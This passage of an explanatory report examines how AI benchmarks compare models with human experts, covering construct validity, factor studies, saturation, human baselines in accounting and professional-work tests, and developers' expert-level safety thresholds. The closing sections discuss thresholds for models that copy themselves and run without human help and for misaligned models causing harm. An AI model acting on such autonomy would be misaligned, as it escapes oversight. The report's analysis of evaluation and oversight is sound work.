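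The experts agreed only 54 per cent of the time (κ = 0.07) on whether a paper defined the ability it tested. Two people who each answered "yes" at random for 78 per cent of papers would have agreed about 66 per cent of the time, so the figures on definitions are rough. The disagreement probably also means that many of the definitions are unclear.

### The recommendations applied to Humanity's Last Exam

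Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which bear on claims of expertise. Humanity's Last Exam is a good case to try them on because "expert-level" appears in the title of its journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

Benchmark designers should define the ability they want to test and measure its parts separately. A question can be "expert-level" because it requires an obscure fact or because it requires hard reasoning, and a model with a better memory gains mainly on questions about facts. A single score across more than a hundred subjects doesn't separate the two.

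The questions should also represent the field, but the organisers filtered out those that leading models could already answer. Suppose a chemist should be able to answer 1,000 questions and models already solve 900 of them. On a test of the other 100, a model that could answer 91 per cent of the whole set would score 10 per cent, and one that could answer 95 per cent would score 50 per cent. Low scores in early 2025 therefore didn't show that models lacked most expert knowledge, and the steep rise since then overstates how much they have gained.

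Another recommendation is to report uncertainty. A score of 40 per cent on all 2,500 questions has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 2 points either way. On the 202 physics questions in the Yale audit, the margin is about 7 points, so small differences between models in one subject mean little. A human baseline would be harder to supply, because nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects. Each question would have to go to specialists in its field who had not written it.

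Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but question the use of its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning".

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Designers can use scores from many models to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it names. Models that do well on it should also do well on other benchmarks of that ability (convergent evidence), and its scores should correlate less with scores on benchmarks of different abilities (discriminant evidence). Cronbach and Meehl's hypothetical anxiety test, described in the first section, relied on both.

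Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.72 across models, and each correlates at 0.36 with a law benchmark. That pattern supports the idea that mathematical ability is distinct from legal ability. If all the correlations were 0.72, the mathematics benchmarks would still agree with each other, but nothing would show that they measured mathematics in particular. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, says that a model may visibly solve mathematical problems, yet the scores give no reason to treat mathematical reasoning as a separate ability.

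Many designers don't collect this evidence. Only 35.2 per cent of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with those on another benchmark of a similar ability.

### Extracting abilities from many scores

Factor models extend this reasoning to a whole table of scores. The basic equation is x = Lf + e, where x is the list of a model's benchmark scores and f is a shorter list of the unobserved abilities underlying them. The loadings, L, measure how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e is the part of each score specific to that benchmark, including measurement error.

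In a model with one common ability and standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on that ability. Suppose the correlation is 0.72 between benchmarks A and B, 0.63 between A and C, and 0.56 between B and C. Multiplying the two correlations that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's loading, 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, so A's loading is 0.9. B's loading is then 0.72/0.9 = 0.8, and C's is 0.63/0.9 = 0.7. Squaring the loadings shows that the common ability explains 81 per cent of the variance in A's scores, 64 per cent in B's and 49 per cent in C's.

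With several abilities, many different sets of loadings fit the same correlations equally well. Researchers choose the set that is easiest to interpret and then name the factors, so a label such as "reasoning" is their interpretation of the pattern.

### Information at a given level of ability

Factor models usually start from total scores, whereas item response theory works question by question. The first section used its simplest version, in which only difficulty varies. A fuller version gives the chance of a correct answer as

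P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^−α(θ − β)),

where θ is ability, β is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing correctly and α is discrimination, which sets how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger test takers. With four options, c is 0.25. If α is 1, the chance of success rises from 45 per cent one unit below the question's difficulty to 80 per cent one unit above it. If α is 2, it rises from 34 to 91 per cent.

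Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the information a question provides about ability, ignoring guessing, as α²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer and α is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. A question is most informative when P is 0.5, and doubling α makes it four times as informative at that point. To locate a system among top experts, a benchmark needs questions that separate test-takers sharply and that top experts get right about half the time.

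In adaptive testing, a computer uses the same principle to choose each new question to match the current estimate of the test taker's ability. The test then needs fewer questions, but someone must first estimate every question's difficulty from other test takers' answers.

### A factor study of 4,395 models

Kearns combined these methods. The data were scores on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, taken from a public leaderboard of open models. The models ranged from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. Larger language models tended to score higher on this factor, and size accounted for 47 per cent of the differences in their scores on it.

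Kearns suspected that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size and made two changes. One converted accuracies with the item response formula, so that equal steps in ability no longer had to produce equal steps in score. On a four-option task, a rise from 90 to 95 per cent then represents more than twice the gain in ability of a rise from 50 to 55. The other let the number of parameters influence each ability directly. The resulting "structured capabilities model" replaced the dominant factor with three large ones, which explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance.

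The thesis's results only weakly support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. Converting the scores without adding size to the model had already split the dominant factor almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent. After Kearns statistically removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models' scores have something in common besides size.

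The evidence that the new model predicts better is also weak. Kearns hid one task at a time and predicted the best-performing language models' scores on it. The new model beat a rival method on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Roughly 70 per cent of it comes from a single task about working out when events happened. The tasks are mostly short puzzles, such as counting objects or spotting sarcasm, so the factors are little evidence of expertise. The attempt is still useful because, unlike a leaderboard, it makes the choice of scale and the role of size explicit.

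### What a general factor shows

Other researchers have found a strong general factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks and finds one factor that explains 75 per cent of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), six major benchmarks all correlate positively with one another, though a coding benchmark and a hard general-knowledge benchmark correlate at just 0.04, and the factor analysis had complete data for only 19 models. These results rule out the naive assumption, which *AI Cartography* (2026) attributes to many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability.

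A strong factor means that a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on others well. It doesn't show that one ability produces all the scores, because separate abilities can improve together as models get newer and larger. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged four to sixteen because both grow with age.

The factor also doesn't show how good the models are, which researchers can learn only by comparing them with people. If every model scored 20 points lower on law, all the correlations would stay the same, but a system that had matched lawyers might fall far short of them.

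If the general-ability factor explains 75 per cent of a benchmark's variance and scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, two models with equal general ability will still typically differ by about 11 points on it (15 × √(2 × 0.25)), though some of that gap is measurement error. Differences specific to a benchmark matter more among leading models, which differ little in general ability. That may be why the model with the best LegalBench score in Thomson Reuters' comparison came last on a benchmark of longer legal work.

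### How benchmarks stop separating models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked 60 text benchmarks for saturation, which MedQA has already reached. Their index is S = e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. S is near 1 when the top five scores are close together and near 0 when they are well separated.

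On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. A benchmark of 1,600 questions is therefore treated as having 40, and if the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth-best 89, its index is 0.81, or high saturation. With all 1,600 questions counted, the gap between the two models is 2.9 standard errors, which clearly separates them, and the index is close to zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full question counts, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18 per cent of them kept the same saturation category.

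Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, affecting 55 per cent of those over five years old and 43 per cent of those up to two, though in the simple comparison this trend could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

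Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions the designers keep secret, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study had almost no power to detect a benefit from secrecy. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that result would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

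Keeping a benchmark's questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it doesn't stop models from getting better at the task. If every leading model scores 97 per cent on a private benchmark without having trained on its questions, the benchmark is saturated, but its scores may still be a valid sign that the models have mastered what it tests.

### Getting it right every time

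Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on average, but people who hire an expert also expect the same quality of work every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper released in November, measures this consistency on easy tasks. One task is to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

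Each model answers every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. This chance is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the chances for the four prompts gives the family's score, which Kelly and colleagues call "family pass^4". It estimates the chance that all sixteen answers, four to each prompt, are correct. One wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts its score from 1 to 1/3.

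The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right, but their family scores averaged 85.8 per cent. The table shows four of the 18 models tested:

| Model | One answer | Four answers to one prompt | Sixteen answers across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

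If errors were random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The leading models do much better because their errors cluster on a few prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always fails about eleven of the 544 prompts and nearly always solves the rest, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often gets a prompt right on one attempt and wrong on another. Across all 18 models, consistent and inconsistent errors account for about equal shares of the lost points. Asking a model the same question several times can reveal inconsistent errors, but not those it makes every time.

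Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier group had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. Misread images account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Some prompts may also be faulty. Of the 18 models, 15 failed one variant about spatial reasoning but rarely missed the other three prompts in its family, though reviewers had checked all four and found them sound.

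The comparison with people is incomplete. Four people attempted each original prompt once, without tools, and were right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than the best models. That figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped prompts that fewer than three of the four solved. Across all the candidate prompts, people were right 80.3 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't give people the variants or ask them to repeat a task, so the study doesn't show whether people are more consistent than the leading models. If people's errors were random, someone who was right 90.8 per cent of the time would get all sixteen answers right only about 21 per cent of the time, but their errors probably cluster too, so the true figure could be much higher.

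## Who the experts are in benchmarks of professional work

A model's lead over "experts" depends on which experts took the test. In October 2026 Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train and test AI, announced that AI now outperforms junior accountants. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reports that 12 accountants averaged about 37 per cent on four tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on each of its 20 attempts.

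### The accountants and their tasks

The tasks simulated the monthly closing of a company's books. Participants had to find the right numbers in the company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours, and their scores ranged from 0 to about 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 always finished within ten minutes. Barton puts the cost of meeting one marking criterion at $10.35 for the accountants and $0.21 for the model. The accountants' figure is based on the median American accountant's wage, not on what Mercor paid.

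All 12 were certified public accountants with about five and a half years' experience on average, so "junior" may understate their experience. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30 per cent and a mid-level one 55 per cent. Barton's summary of the study doesn't cover how Mercor found the 12, what it paid them or which software they could use, any of which could affect the scores. For example, an accountant paid a flat fee has little reason to spend a third hour checking.

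The tasks came from APEX-Accounting, a benchmark whose writers tried to stump AI models by adding realistic requirements that are easy to miss. One overlooked number could ruin the score. Mercor simplified the tasks for the study, which was meant to measure how much AI helps accountants, but had to drop that measurement because the models alone got everything right. The full benchmark is harder. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* gives a top score of 56.4 per cent at launch, and its *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* gives a later top score of 71.5 per cent.

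Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject. It told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year. It can use a finding that models beat accountants to show what expert data can achieve, and a finding that models still lack some skill to show customers what to buy next. But Barton acknowledges that the study tested what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions. The study left out clients, colleagues and knowledge built up on the job.

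### What twelve people can show

The study is good evidence that Claude Opus 5 beats typical accountants of this kind on these four tasks. If the accountants' individual averages had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the group's average would run from about 24 to 50 per cent, still far below 100. The model's 20 attempts repeat the same four tasks, so they show that it solves those tasks consistently but are weak evidence of how it would do on others.

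Barton also reports that the models beat the best accountant in the study, but this is much weaker evidence about the best accountants in the profession. The best of n people drawn at random ranks, on average, at the n/(n + 1) quantile of the population. For 12 people that is 12/13, or about the 92nd percentile. The chance that 12 such people include anyone from the top 1 per cent is 1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 11 per cent. For the 21 physicians in Microsoft's diagnostic study it would be 19 per cent.

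Researchers need 299 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such person, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99<sup>n</sup> is at most 0.05. They would then still have to work out which of the 299 it was, and the highest scorer may just have been lucky.

These figures assume a random draw from the whole profession, but Mercor's accountants were not chosen that way. A group limited to people early in their careers may have no chance of including someone from the top 1 per cent, however large it is. People who accept short contracts may also differ from those too busy to take them.

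### Finding top experts without the test

Researchers who want to compare a model with top experts have to find those experts through some sign of ability that is independent of the benchmark, such as credentials, nomination by peers, track record or measured outcomes. Choosing the people who score highest on the benchmark would assume that it measures expertise, which is one of the things the comparison should check.

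Credentials can't single out the best accountants, because nearly all of their colleagues hold the same licence.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who studied chess players, musicians and doctors, argued that experience is a poor substitute for performance. In a 2007 article, Ericsson, Michael Prietula and Edward Cokely wrote that psychotherapists with decades of practice were not reliably more successful than beginners with three months' training. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge and quality of care. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure. Some of those doctors may have trained under older guidelines. Exceptions include the vascular surgeons described in the first section, whose patients did better when the surgeon had more experience.

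Reputation has similar problems. James Shanteau and David Weiss, psychologists who studied how to recognise experts, warned that peers may nominate whoever is popular or well known. Similarly, in the study of newly trained hospital doctors described in the section on medical licensing, supervisors' ratings predicted none of the patient outcomes.

Ericsson's alternative was to look for people who consistently outperform their peers on representative tasks. Chess makes this easy, because a player's rating sums up results against hundreds of opponents. Surgeons' outcomes are measured too, but they depend heavily on chance. Suppose one surgeon in ten has a true death rate of 1 per cent and the rest have a rate of 2 per cent. Fewer than a quarter of the surgeons who lose no patients in 100 operations will be from the better group. Patients also differ in how ill they are, so researchers would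 have to adjust for that before comparing surgeons.

Many professional judgements have no agreed right answer to check against. For these judgements, Weiss and Shanteau proposed dividing the variance between a judge's average ratings of different cases by the average variance between repeated ratings of the same case. Suppose an accountant rates the risk of error in three companies' books, twice each, and gives 18 and 22, 48 and 52, and 78 and 82. The averages are 20, 50 and 80, with a variance of 900, and the variance within each pair is 8, so the ratio is about 112. Another accountant gives 30 and 50, 40 and 60, and 50 and 70. Their ratio is only 100/200, or 0.5, because their repeated ratings of the same company vary more than their average ratings of different companies.

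A high ratio is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. Someone who rated risk by the length of a company's name would be perfectly consistent and distinguish between companies very well.

Looking for top people is also more useful in some fields than in others. In a 1992 review, Shanteau listed accountants, weather forecasters and livestock judges among the experts who tend to perform well, and psychiatrists and stockbrokers among those who tend to perform badly. Experts do better where tasks repeat and they can get feedback, as in closing a company's books every month. Senior accountants may therefore be considerably better at Mercor's tasks than the 12 who took part.

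Even an imperfect indicator of ability reduces the number of people needed to include a top performer. With people drawn at random, it takes 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the top 1 per cent on performance. If an indicator and true performance both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, about 13 per cent of the people in the top 1 per cent on the indicator are also in the top 1 per cent on performance, so 22 of them are enough. With a correlation of 0.2, which may be closer to the truth for years of experience, it takes nearly 90.

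Testing a second group of people would also show whether a benchmark measures expertise at all. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page mentions such a test for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65 per cent and skilled people from other fields score 34 per cent, even with web access. If senior accountants did no better than junior ones on Mercor's tasks, that would suggest the tasks measured patience more than accounting skill.

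### Three benchmarks built from experts' work

Larger benchmarks of professional work also recruit experts, but mostly to write the tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The experts needed at least four years in their occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management, and they had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. They averaged 14 years' experience. These requirements are stricter than those Mercor describes, but they rely largely on experience and reputation.

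Each GDPval task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same occupation compare the human's work with a model's without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6 per cent in 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5.

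Ties make these figures harder to interpret. If ties count as wins, a model that wins 30 comparisons in 100, ties 20 and loses 50 scores 50 per cent, although it loses far more often than it wins. Graders also agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time. If there were no ties and each grader independently picked the better work with the same probability q, agreement would be q² + (1 − q)², which gives a q of about 0.82. A model whose work was always slightly better would then win only about 82 per cent of comparisons. Graders probably agree more when the gap is wide, but a win rate in the eighties does little to show whether a model is at the level of a good professional or of the best one.

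Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with that of increasingly strong models, so that scores never reach a ceiling. Artificial Analysis runs such a version, which rates models by Elo, a system borrowed from chess. It fixes one DeepSeek model at 1600, and its top model, Claude Opus 5.5, has 1866. A gap of 266 points means that the higher-rated model should win about 82 per cent of comparisons. The ratings still distinguish between models, but they no longer show how models compare with professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists Elo ratings of this kind in its results table and gives no win rate against professionals.

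*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance with 1,346 tasks in fields such as finance, law and education. Its experts had at least three years' practical experience, and about 61 per cent were affiliated with leading Chinese institutions. The experts wrote tasks from their own work and were told to choose ones that models would probably fail. A panel then kept those that were hard for current models. Language models drafted a rubric for each task, usually with 15 to 40 criteria, and experts revised it.

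Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers, using an example marked by experts as a guide. It agrees with experts more often than it disagrees, by 52 percentage points, which means it agrees about 76 per cent of the time if every case counts as one or the other. It doesn't seem to favour its own answers, since it came last of the 14 models listed. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 66.2 per cent.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, go furthest towards complete projects. More than 250 experts contributed work they had already finished, often over days or weeks, and a committee of experts reviewed each task. The tasks cover 55 fields and require an AI agent to use professional software on a virtual computer, with a limit of five hours. Scripts check most of the results. In a manufacturing task, for instance, a single collision in the path of a cutting tool reduces the score to zero,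 however good the rest is. The best agent fully passed 24 per cent of the tasks in June 2026. By late 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon had passed 45.9 per cent of a revised set of 122. (Snorkel AI helps to fund the benchmark.)

### One model, three verdicts

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took all three tests within a few months:

| | GDPval | XpertBench | Agents' Last Exam |
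|---|---|---|---|
| Task source | Professionals' work | Experts' work, filtered for difficulty | Experts' finished projects |
| Grading | Blind comparison by professionals | AI judge with a rubric | Mostly scripts |
| Standard for success | As good as one professional's work | Full marks on the rubric | Every requirement met |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 64.8% | 7.2–20.5% |
| Recent leading score | 84.9% | 66.2% | 45.9% |

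A reader could conclude from the first column that GPT-5.4 usually matched professionals, and from the last that it could hardly do their jobs. The main results of Liu and colleagues' benchmark and of *Agents' Last Exam* don't include a score for people, so the distance from human level is unknown. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as evidence of an "expert-gap", and The College Fix draws a similar conclusion from *Agents' Last Exam* in the headline of *‘Far from human level’* (2026).

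It could be small, or even negative. None of the accountants' attempts in Mercor's study scored above about 90 per cent, so all 12 would have scored zero under a rule that counts only perfect work. Doctors who wrote replies for HealthBench, described in the section on medical AI, earned 13 per cent of the available points. If errors were independent, a professional who met each of 20 requirements 96 per cent of the time would fully pass 44 per cent of tasks. The expert who supplied a project has a perfect score only because the finished project is the answer key. Another expert with five hours and a written brief would probably score lower.

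The tasks differ too. GDPval supplies the full context in one precise request, whereas *Agents' Last Exam* also tests whether a model can operate specialised software. Sun and colleagues found that agents often wrote their own scripts instead of using the intended program, and they traced about three-quarters of one agent's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. GDPval would largely miss these weaknesses, which matter to anyone who wants to delegate a whole project.

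A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that lets it act on a computer. GPT-5.4 scored 7.2 per cent with one harness and 20.5 per cent with another. The choice of metric can also change the score. On the revised *Agents' Last Exam*, Snorkel AI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3 per cent counting only full passes and 48.4 per cent with partial credit. OpenAI had advertised 52.7 per cent for the same model on the original set, apparently counting partial credit.

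### A checklist for human baselines

In 2025 Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and published a checklist for making them more rigorous. It follows a study from planning to publication:

- Design: give people and models comparable questions, and test enough people to detect a difference that matters.
- Recruitment: define the population the baseline should represent, and report how participants were found and what qualified them.
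- Execution: report the instructions, training, pay, time and tools that participants had.
- Analysis: score people and models by the same rules, and give the uncertainty in both results.
- Documentation: publish the materials and, where privacy allows, the participants' answers.

Wei and colleagues accept that good baselines are expensive and ask researchers who can't afford one to limit their claims. By that standard, the claim "AI outperforms junior accountants" should be narrowed to "AI outperforms a small group of licensed accountants on four file-search tasks".

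Few benchmark designers report this much. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. In chemistry and biology, where developers use comparisons with humans to judge whether a model is dangerous, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a similar reporting standard. It covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they had. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

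The likely explanation for *Agents' Last Exam* is cost. If another professional needed 20 hours for each of the 122 tasks and charged $60 an hour, one attempt at every task would cost about $146,000. The resulting pass rate would have a margin of error of up to nine percentage points, precise enough to show whether 45.9 per cent is far below what a competent professional achieves.

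## Expert-level thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

AI developers also compare their models with human experts to decide when a model has become dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy built around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability that trigger an obligation, such as stronger security, tighter limits on what a model will answer, or a published risk assessment. Unlike a candidate who gains permissions by passing a licensing examination, a developer takes on extra duties when its model reaches a threshold, so it has a reason to conclude that the model falls short.

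A developer can make two kinds of error in applying a threshold, as examiners can with a pass mark. If it announces too early that a model has crossed the threshold, it pays for safeguards it didn't yet need and may fall behind competitors. If it announces this too late, other people bear much of the harm.

### Testable and untestable wording

The table shows the thresholds that refer to human researchers. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's from its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

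| Developer | Threshold | Testable as it stands | Open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers | Cost no more than five times that of the staff | "fully substitute" |
| Anthropic | "Double the rate of progress", observed or expected, plausibly because of AI | The factor of two, given an agreed measure and baseline | "aggregate capabilities", "substantially attributable" |
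| OpenAI (High) | As useful as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | The comparison year, 2024 | "highly performant", "mid-career" |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A "superhuman" research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | The fraction, one-fifth | "superhuman", what counts as a generation |
| Google DeepMind | Could "fully automate" the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The cost | "fully automate" |

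The numbers are the easiest parts to test, but each depends on a vaguer term. Release dates would show whether OpenAI had produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time, if OpenAI said in advance which releases counted as generations. Its "mid-career research engineer" resembles the borderline candidate whom judges imagine when they set a pass mark, but the threshold does not describe what such an engineer can do. A direct test would give some researchers the model and others a human assistant, then compare what they produced over several months.

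Developers usually publish whether a model has reached a threshold. According to FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's two thresholds for machine-learning research, automation and acceleration, as not reached.

### Virologists, models and novices

Biology thresholds refer to experts too. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known type of weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons and depends on whether a model could replace "one of a small number" of world-leading specialists on a well-funded team. Footnotes specify that the small number is in the hundreds and that the comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. This is more precise than most claims about top experts because it indicates how many such people there are. But nobody can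 safely test this ability directly, so developers rely on substitutes such as written tests.

In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about solving practical laboratory problems. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the virologists.

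This human baseline is better than most because the experts worked within their own fields and could look things up. But the scoring exaggerates the model's lead, because a question earns credit only if the test taker judges all of its statements correctly. If each question had five independent statements, someone who judged 74 per cent of statements correctly would score 22 per cent, and someone who judged 85 per cent correctly would score 44 per cent.

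The lower threshold concerns how much a model helps people who are not experts, which a comparison with experts also doesn't measure. Researchers have to observe non-experts using the model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it ran a trial in which participants wrote plans for experts to grade. Participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic then applied its stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not decided that it had.

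Practical work has given a less clear result. In a randomised trial reported by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About four of those who could use language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with about five of those who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to detect even a large effect. When the researchers pooled the results of the individual tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

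A written test can still be useful as a screen. A model that can't explain why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through that failure, so a low score is reassuring. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show how much the model would help a beginner.

### How Anthropic rewrote its research threshold

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its threshold for AI research, with reasons. The company worries that AI systems able to speed up AI research could bring on every other danger before anyone can prepare for it.

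The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The closest equivalent covered models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help, which Anthropic tested for with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that these abilities did not by themselves require stronger safeguards, and added a threshold for AI research. A model could cross it by automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or by speeding up progress enough to fit two average years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind leading models, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years' growth in one would be roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35).

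The 2024 version also stopped specifying tests in advance. Anthropic argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was well below the threshold. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, but it also lets the company choose its evidence after seeing the results.

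In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, setting the lower at an entry-level researcher and the higher at dramatic acceleration. To rule out the lower level, it used research engineering tasks and surveys of its own staff. The tasks soon became too easy. The forum user wunan relayed a reading of one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models), according to which every test of AI research was close to saturation and heavy users reported a median twofold speed-up.

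Such self-reports are poor evidence. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a later survey, asked Anthropic to publish basic details such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it.

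By 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that the lower level was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that level. Two weeks later, version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy, dropped the entry-level researcher as a bar. That bar had carried a duty to argue that misaligned models would not cause serious harm. A similar duty remains under a separate threshold for models with access to sensitive systems.

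The rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

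Anthropic has since revised the research threshold twice. Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April 2026 version 3.1 specified that it meant doubling progress in overall capabilities.

The July revision, version 3.4, addressed the case in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose progress used to run at 100 units a year, would now have slowed to 50 without AI tools, and runs at 100 with them. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Version 3.4 doesn't count this as a crossing. It requires progress at double both the expected rate and the fastest rate that Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The company's reason is that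 the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend doesn't indicate. The argument is sound, but the revision made the bar harder to reach in at least one situation, and it took effect a week before the date at which Anthropic assessed its models for its next risk report.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The public version of that report, published in August 2026, said that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor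 of 1.97.

The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it obscured how close the call was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an earlier review that May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

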